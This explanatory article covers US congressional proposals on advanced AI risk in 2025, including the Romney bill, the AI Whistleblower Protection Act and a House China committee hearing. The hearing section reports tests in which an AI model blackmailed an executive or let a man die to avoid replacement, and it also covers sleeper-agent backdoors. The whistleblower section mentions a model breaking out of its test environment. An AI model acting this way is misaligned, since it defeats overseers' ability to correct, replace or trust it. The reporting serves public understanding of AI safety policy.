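# Bipartisan Proposals on Advanced AI Risk in the US Congress, 2025

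## How a bill moves through Congress, and where AI risk legislation stood when 2025 began

In 2025 a small group of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress addressed the danger that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Members introduced one bill to protect AI company employees who report such dangers and another to require federal testing of the most capable models. A House committee questioned witnesses on the subject, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Neither bill became law that year, but the annual defense policy law included a few narrower provisions.

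That record is easy to misread without knowing that nearly all bills in Congress die, most of them without a vote. The 2025 proposals also had predecessors. In 2023, senators of both parties outlined a licensing system for advanced AI, and in December 2024 five senators introduced a detailed bill on the subject, two weeks before it was bound to expire.

### The risks in question

"Advanced AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time and those developers are expected to build next. Each of these systems is called a frontier model.

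Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The usual examples in Congress are a biological weapon built with an AI model's help, an attack on infrastructure such as the power grid, and an AI system that humans cannot control. In the first two, a person uses AI to do harm, which people in the field call misuse.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to intend harm. A bill can deal thoroughly with misuse without addressing loss of control, because testing whether a model will help someone make nerve gas reveals little about whether it would resist being shut down.

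Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. Both definitions leave open which tasks count and whose ability is the standard. The testing bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has its own definitions of superintelligence and loss of control.

### From introduction to law

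Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill. That member is the sponsor, and members who formally add their names are cosponsors. Sponsors often recruit a few cosponsors before introducing a bill to show that the idea has support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The chamber gives the bill a number, starting with "H.R." in the House and "S." in the Senate, and refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The House may split a bill among several committees, while the Senate almost always sends it to just one.

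Most bills never get past committee. A committee receives far more bills than it can study, and its chair, who always comes from the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The chair may schedule a hearing, where invited witnesses discuss a proposal's merits, but a bill can advance without one, and a committee can hold a hearing on a topic without considering a specific bill. The decisive step is the markup, where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to vote yes. A chair who dislikes a bill can therefore block it by taking no action, without anyone in Congress having to vote against it.

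Few bills become law. Rogers (2025) counted 19,316 bills introduced in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), and Legis1 puts the number that became law at 274, or about one in seventy. The 118th was unusually unproductive, but most bills fail in any Congress, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that members objected to its contents.

A bill that leaves committee must then reach the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the schedule. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate, forbids amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, or they can have the House adopt a special rule for the bill and pass it with a simple majority. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on an ordinary bill, so opponents can block a final vote by threatening to prolong debate indefinitely, which is called a filibuster. To end debate,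 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, the Senate must wait two days of session, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must then vote in favor. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats in 2025, so an ordinary bill on AI needed at least seven votes from outside the party. This is one reason sponsors look for a partner from the other party before they introduce a bill. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a special process that lets a simple majority pass tax and spending bills.

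Both chambers must then approve identical text. To save time, sponsors often have an ally introduce a matching bill, called a companion bill, in the other chamber so that committees in both can start work. The president can sign or veto the bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and seldom succeeds, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position well before the final vote. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress. Any bill still pending when that Congress ends expires, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it.

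Members of Congress can also try to get their proposals written into laws that Congress passes every year because the government needs them to run. The most dependable of these "must-pass" laws is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked the roughly 550 Senate bills in each Congress that left committee or bypassed it, and used text analysis to find bill language that reappeared in other laws. In the 2017–2018 Congress, 36 of these bills (7%) became law this way. In the 2021–2022 Congress, 102 did (18%), and the share that died in the Senate had fallen from 49% to 37%.

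House bills fare worse when they cross to the Senate. In each of the three Congresses that Volden and Wiseman studied, more than 700 House bills reached the Senate, and between 56% and 61% of them died there without any action. In each Congress, 28% became law on their own, while the share absorbed into larger laws rose from 7% to 12%. These bills had already passed the House, so the figures are a poor guide to the chances of a newly introduced bill. The share absorbed into larger laws does suggest that a search for AI risk legislation has to include the annual defense bill, the NDAA. In July 2026, for instance, the House passed an NDAA for the following fiscal year that contained a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, with whistleblower protections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

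Volden and Wiseman point out that lawmaking by package is less transparent. A member's vote for a defense bill of more than a trillion dollars reveals almost nothing about what they think of one AI provision in it.

### Licensing: the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023

On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation centered on licensing. They were the chair and the senior minority member of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology. Under the text Blumenthal's office published, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or if their models were used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get and keep a license, they would have to test models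 before release, manage risks, govern their data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit them.

Much of the rest concerned harms that people were already suffering, such as sexual deepfakes and violations of privacy and civil rights. The senators wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies, and wanted export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. Catastrophic risk was at most one concern among several. The framework was an outline, with no bill number and nothing for a committee to vote on. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators introduced their bill on testing advanced models in September 2025, two years after the framework.

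### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024

In April 2024 a second group of senators, Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine), sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced models. The working group, led by the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, left most of the drafting of legislation to the committees, National Journal reported in *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*. The four senators collected comments, were joined by Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire), and introduced S. 5616, the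 *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Its head, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, would need Senate confirmation and a background in national security. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy, the National Security Agency and the office that administers export controls, would each have to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, presumably because AI specialists are expensive to hire. The bill authorized $50 million.

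The bill would have covered only models that met three conditions. First, the model's training had to have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Lawmakers use the total number of operations, known as training compute, as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Second, the model had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. Third, users in the United States had to have access to it. The sponsors described their target as models "still yet to be developed", so by their account the bill would not have applied to any model on the market when they introduced it.

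A fixed number becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computation. The sponsors partly anticipated this, and their bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. Congress would then have had to pass another law to make those changes.

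Starting before a model was finished, the bill would have required developers to follow federal standards for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. They would also have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of very large data centers would have had to report the centers' locations. The cutoff for a data center was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the training threshold for a covered model in a little under twelve days at full capacity.

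Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation would have compared how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat with the model and without it. A model that only repeated information found in any good library would presumably have passed. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, called this a "take-home test". The term fits because the developer would have run the evaluation itself and reported its own results.

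The Under Secretary could then choose to open a review, which could last up to 90 days from when the office accepted the notice. Officials would score the results against a standard rubric and could demand more material. If they concluded that the developer had not done enough about the weapons and cyber risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment, with an explanation. The developer could ask for a second review, which also had to finish within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

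The bill was much less restrictive than the 2023 licensing plan and covered a much narrower set of harms, but its penalties were severe. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and a company that failed to comply with any part of the law would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their summary, and although the bill did not use those words, it came close to creating one. Release was the default, and developers needed no license or sign-off. Nothing in the text expressly required them to hold a model back during a review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. "Deploy" meant giving access to people outside the company, including by open-source release, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without triggering the pre-deployment test.

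The bill's narrowness shows most clearly in a limit that the senators wrote in twice. The red-teaming standards could address only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the office could not require developers to test for anything else. The bill never mentions loss of control. The nearest thing to it is a study every two years of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", with a report to Congress. Supporters sometimes described the bill more broadly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it as the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI and said it would guard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). But the office could not require developers to test for misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

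The sponsors' language had also narrowed. When Romney announced the framework in April, he spoke of enormous risks "to national security and our humanity at large". In December he used nearly the same sentence but dropped the reference to humanity. One plausible reason is that the senators had official backing on national security. The bill's findings cite warnings from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence community, all of which concern AI helping with weapons.

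### What became of the bill

S. 5616 had no realistic chance of passing. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists its introduction as the only action on it. LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB5616* shows no companion bill in the House. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after it was introduced. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day.

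The senators may have meant the bill as a draft for others to pick up, which would help explain its timing. Romney said he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "launchpad for action next Congress". The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, and Moran sat on the committee that would have handled a new version, but none of them appears to have reintroduced it in 2025 or 2026.

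Parts of the design returned in later bills. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of House members led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also rely on a new Under Secretary of Commerce but otherwise differs a good deal from the 2024 bill. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend even a developer's internal use of a model, which the 2024 bill did not provide for, and the act would bar states from passing new laws on several of the subjects it covers. The same month Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill with a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Lau and colleagues.

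### January 2025

The administration that Romney had hoped to interest reduced federal oversight of AI instead. On his first day in office, January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later, a new order made American dominance in AI the stated policy of the United States. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which tested models by voluntary agreement with companies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He did not need Congress's approval because, as FedScoop pointed out, Congress had never formally authorized the institute. The White House argued that heavy regulation would slow innovation and weaken the country against China,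 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The sponsors of the 2024 bill had also been concerned with China and had put "American Dominance" in its title, but they treated safety review as part of staying ahead, while the new administration treated most regulation as a handicap. Many Republican leaders in Congress agreed with the administration. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a "light-touch" approach that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee, which had received the Romney bill in December and would receive Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill in September.

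## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The first of the 2025 proposals, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers and crimes involving AI. It would place no requirements on AI models. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it on May 15, 2025. His original cosponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley, and the Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later.

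Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. BillTrack50 lists six more House sponsors, including John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on competition with China.

### The exit agreements at OpenAI

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing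 their concerns. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Grassley's office then obtained a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for a tip. Luskin reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024 about the alleged use of illegally restrictive nondisclosure agreements, and his office cites his letter as background to the bill.

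### What workers could report, and to whom

The bill uses two defined terms for what a worker can report. One of them, "AI security vulnerability," means "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" means at or beyond the state of the art at the time, so the definition covers poor security around a lab's newest model but not the loss of an obsolete one.

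The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of the definition is the bill's main innovation for private-sector workers, because it applies even if nobody has broken a law.

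The bill's danger clause is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk and loss of control, though the bill mentions neither. Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency could have claimed the bill's protection. The clause also covers dangers far short of catastrophe. The bill has no training-compute threshold, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays people for work, so a nurse who reports that a hospital is ignoring dangerous errors by a diagnostic AI system would probably be protected too.

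The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. They can report to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company who they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or stop the problem. They can also report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not protect people who go to a journalist or post their concerns online.

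Workers do not have to be right to be protected. Luskin describes the standard as good faith, but the U.S. Senate text is slightly stricter because the worker must "reasonably" believe that the conduct is a vulnerability or a violation. A worker who makes an honest mistake would therefore be protected only if a sensible person in the same position could have made it.

### From a complaint to a jury

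The bill would forbid employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass a worker because of a protected report. It would also forbid retaliation after the worker leaves the company. A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure borrowed from a 2000 law that protects airline workers. The worker would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer would then lose unless it proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

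That rule matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is for an outsider or a court to establish why a company fired someone.

A worker can sue in federal district court and have a jury hear the case if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith. The bill allows six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when the worker learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. But the worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the airline law allows only 90 days to do that. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint, so a worker who waited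 four months could probably neither file one nor sue.

A worker who wins would get their job back with the seniority they would have had, plus twice their lost pay with interest. The employer would also owe compensatory damages, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees, and the department or the court could order other remedies. No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before seeking relief.

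The bill does not offer whistleblowers rewards. Luskin cites an analysis of Justice Department figures in which whistleblower tips account for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money the government recovered between 1987 and 2023. But the False Claims Act, the main law behind those recoveries, gives whistleblowers a share of the money, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would come forward under a law that only protects their jobs.

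### An engineer reports a skipped test

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that managers, running late for a launch, have skipped a test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company's safety policy called for the test, but no law did. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then writes to a senator, and the company fires her.

Current federal law would do little to protect her. The Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard but covers only government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. She might have a claim under securities law, for example, if the company had misled its investors about the test. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues note that New York's goes further. California's SB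 53, a state law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, protects warnings about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A biological weapon could meet that threshold, so she might have a case if she worked in San Francisco but not in another state.

The bill would protect both her conversation with her manager and her letter to the senator if it covers what she reported. Nobody broke federal law or left the model open to theft, so her case depends on the danger clause. If earlier results had shown the model giving useful advice on growing a pathogen, she could reasonably believe that a specific danger existed and that skipping the next test was a failure to respond to it. She could then seek her job back. If her salary had been $300,000 and she had been out of work for a year, she could also claim $600,000 in back pay, twice her lost salary, plus interest.

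Her claim is much weaker if the company had no such results. The test is meant to show whether the danger exists, so if a company skips it early enough, employees have nothing specific to report. Luskin proposed closing this gap by counting a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols as an AI violation, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. Even with that change, the bill would not require the company to run the test or the senator to act on the letter.

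### Endorsements and criticism

Six organizations backed the bill when Grassley introduced it, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing and fraud, while the Center for AI Policy, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation work on AI policy. Later that year, 22 groups wrote in support to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee has jurisdiction over the bill. They included consumer, labor and child-safety organizations, but no AI company. The groups argued that insiders had warned of AI's risks before regulators did, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

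The most detailed criticism comes from supporters who want a stronger bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and should be deleted. They argue that a worker would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, while a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

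This overstates the burden somewhat. The bill protects reports of conduct that a worker reasonably believes is a violation, so the engineer would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, but not proof. The wording may also be meant to keep employees from claiming protection for reports about dangers the company is already handling properly. Still, the bill does not define "appropriately", and Gitau and colleagues are probably right that courts would take years to settle its meaning.

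They also point out that the bill leaves out many of the people who test frontier models. Developers often let independent organizations evaluate a model before release under an unpaid agreement. The researchers who do this work are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so the bill would not protect them if the developer retaliated. Grassley met a similar problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud. He helped write its whistleblower provision and later protested that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

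Back pay raises another difficulty, because AI companies pay their staff heavily in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether shares a worker has not yet earned count as lost pay. The bill also does not stop a company from withdrawing its sponsorship of a foreign employee's visa, which could force the employee to leave the country.

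The most telling criticism is that companies could still ask departing staff to sign the kind of agreement that prompted the bill. A company could not enforce the agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but people who did not know their rights might stay silent. Gitau and colleagues would copy an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede reports to that agency. They would also protect public warnings when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. As written, the bill would have let Kokotajlo go to Congress or a regulator whatever he had signed, but it would have done little for him because he wanted to be free to warn the public.

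### Stalled in committee

The bill had not left committee by late 2026. BillTrack50 lists the last Senate action as the bill's referral to the HELP Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The House bill has been with the Committee on Education and Workforce since that same day. Grassley chairs a powerful committee, but the bill went to HELP because it concerns employment, and he cannot schedule a markup there. Only one of the HELP Committee's 23 members, Hawley, is a cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Unless Congress acts, both bills will expire on January 3, 2027.

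In June 2026 Grassley and Coons instead offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Senators filed more than 230 amendments to the bill the same day. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the Grassley-Coons amendment "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it is on file and a senator can still call it up. By mid-October the Senate's version of the bill had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A month later Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated provision on Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). Obernolte also included AI whistleblower protections in a June 2026 discussion draft of a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act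 of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) records that on May 21, 2026, the Senate took up, without objection, a bill to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, from reprisals ordered by federal employees. By November 30, a contractor whistleblower bill was on the House floor schedule, according to Newsroom America. General hostility to whistleblowers therefore does not explain the delay to Grassley's bill. But the other legislation targets abuses by government officials, while Grassley's would expose private companies in a politically favored industry to lawsuits.

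### Why it drew more sponsors than mandatory testing

Seven senators have sponsored the bill, more than have sponsored Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal for mandatory testing of advanced AI. Grassley has worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s, and his reputation probably helped. The design was also familiar. Congress had passed similar protections for workers in nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and finance in 2010, so senators did not have to create an agency or decide which models were dangerous.

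The bill also appeals to members with different concerns. Coons emphasized how much more technology companies know about their products' risks than regulators do. Hansen reported for MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that Obernolte called protection for people who report security flaws "a matter of national security". A member worried about Chinese theft of American models can support the bill without believing that AI might escape human control, so support for it is weak evidence of a member's view of catastrophic risk. Luskin argues that the authorities depend more on insiders when an industry has few rules, which gives a senator who opposes regulation, such as testing mandates, a reason to support whistleblowers.

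In 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu similarly included whistleblower protections in a broad AI bill but left out testing requirements and the preemption of state laws. "It is not designed to be controversial," he told CNBC in an interview that his office republished as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

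## The House China committee's hearing of 25 June 2025

Six weeks after Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill, the House China committee questioned three witnesses about AI for an hour and forty minutes. Members of both parties asked what would happen if people lost control of it, though most of the discussion was about staying ahead of China. Moolenaar, the committee's chair, titled the hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee, formally the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, can investigate and hold hearings but cannot advance legislation.

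Some observers still saw the hearing as a turning point. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that lawmakers had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), suggests that this description fits a few members much better than the committee as a whole.

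### The witnesses

Thomas Mahnken runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense strategy think tank. Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, said the United States could fail either by slowing down out of fear until China overtook it or by carelessly letting China keep taking its inventions and data. He wanted the government to create strong demand for AI in areas vital to national security and the economy, and to guard data more closely. He accepted that some regulation is necessary, and when a member asked what mistakes Congress might make, he listed both overregulation and leaving everything to the free market. But he worried more that Americans would hold themselves back by dwelling on what could go wrong. He suspected, without offering evidence, that nobody in China was having the same conversation.

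Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He argued that the United States is in two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. This is ordinary great-power rivalry with new tools, and a country benefits from being ahead. The second is toward superintelligence, and Beall (2025) wrote in his written statement that this race "cannot be won – only survived". He described it as humanity against time, because people may lose control of such a system. If he is right, reaching superintelligence first would not protect a country.

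But he did not fully separate the two races. He said that superintelligence would be especially dangerous if a hostile nation like China developed it, and the disasters he listed, such as a wrecked power grid or an incurable virus, could come from misuse as easily as from loss of control. A listener worried only about China could agree with nearly everything he said and conclude that America should hurry.

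Beall grouped his recommendations under "protect", "promote" and "prepare". To protect American technology, he wanted to close gaps in export controls, and he cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. To promote it, he wanted deregulation and faster adoption by the military.

Beall's recommendation to prepare concerned loss of control. He urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for the risk that people lose control of them and the risk that someone turns them into weapons. He said members needed the data to make informed choices for the public. He did not explain why the program should be classified, but detailed findings about how a model helps someone build a weapon would also be useful to someone building one. Romney's 2024 bill had left loss of control out of its required tests,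 but Hawley and Blumenthal included it in the evaluation program they proposed in September 2025.

Beall also argued for talking to China. Speaking at the hearing, he proposed a narrow dialogue about reducing risks, and only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. The United States would keep competing in commerce and military power and objecting to forced labor, but he argued that rivals can still share an interest in avoiding mutual destruction. In writing, he compared this to the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and went further by suggesting that the two countries may need a treaty. In both versions, a deal depends on each side being able to verify what the other is doing, but he did not say how they would do that.

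Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was the only witness from an AI company. Clark (2025) argued in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that the country had to both win the AI race and get safety right. He thought developers might be able to build AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. He also wanted the government to invest in testing by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for national security risks and misbehavior by the model itself.

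His example of misbehavior came up repeatedly that morning. Anthropic's researchers had told its Claude Opus 4 model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair to preserve itself. Clark said that models from every major lab behave similarly in such tests, and that Anthropic had not seen the behavior in the real world.

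Clark concluded that America can manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. His evidence was mostly about misuse. In Anthropic's tests, an updated model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 4 of 24 alarming questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. That is a real difference in safeguards, even though Claude answered about half of the questions, but it does not show that an American company could manage a powerful model that resisted replacement. Anthropic also stood to gain from some of what Clark requested, since it sells models to intelligence agencies and wanted the country to add 50 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2027.

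### Four members on losing control

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the subject before any witness spoke. He played a clip that he said came from the science fiction film *The Matrix*, and described it as showing the last humans fighting a rogue AI army that had escaped human control. A few sentences later he turned to China's push to dominate AGI, but he said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe".

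Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans, a requirement he called common sense. It would be very demanding as policy, because researchers have no accepted way to confirm that a system is aligned and people disagree about whose values count. The bill would have to specify who decides and on what evidence. Taken literally, the requirement would also reverse the Romney bill's default in favor of release.

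Krishnamoorthi was still preparing the AGI Safety Act at the time of the hearing, and there is no sign that he had introduced it by late 2026. After the hearing, a writer on the online forum LessWrong noted in *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* that he had yet to do so. On the day of the hearing, he and Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

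Krishnamoorthi pressed Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which a fictional man called Kyle wanted to replace an AI called Alex. Alex had the chance to let Kyle die, and chose to save itself. Clark first answered in general terms about testing models in extreme scenarios. When Krishnamoorthi insisted that the answer was yes, Clark said, "Correct."

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. He found it disturbing that his own computer might turn on him and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. Publishing the research is useful because the public may hear of a problem early, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to fix it.

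Dunn then asked if a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterward. Clark said it could. Anthropic had shown that a developer can plant a "sleeper agent" in a model, meaning behavior that stays hidden until a trigger phrase activates it. One of the company's teams would need about a month to search a single model for one. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". His questions had moved from a machine that nobody controls to sabotage by China, since someone has to plant a sleeper agent on purpose.

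Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, began by saying that government should get out of innovators' way. He then explained that programmers do not write each rule of a modern AI system, as they did with older software, and that the system in effect writes its own. He said AI would soon conduct its own research and development and solve problems in ways that people sometimes cannot control. The danger is that each generation of AI could pass its faults to the next while humans check less and less of the work. Clark said that nobody would want a system that very occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

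Moran also asked the witnesses what red line the United States cannot allow China to cross. Beall's answer was automated research, the point at which an AGI-level system could take control of its own future and build its successors. Moran said he absolutely agreed, but they may have meant different things. Beall had described a line that is dangerous for anyone to cross, whereas Moran compared the moment to America's rise as a superpower and repeated that the country had to win. In July 2026 he nevertheless joined Ted Lieu in introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*.

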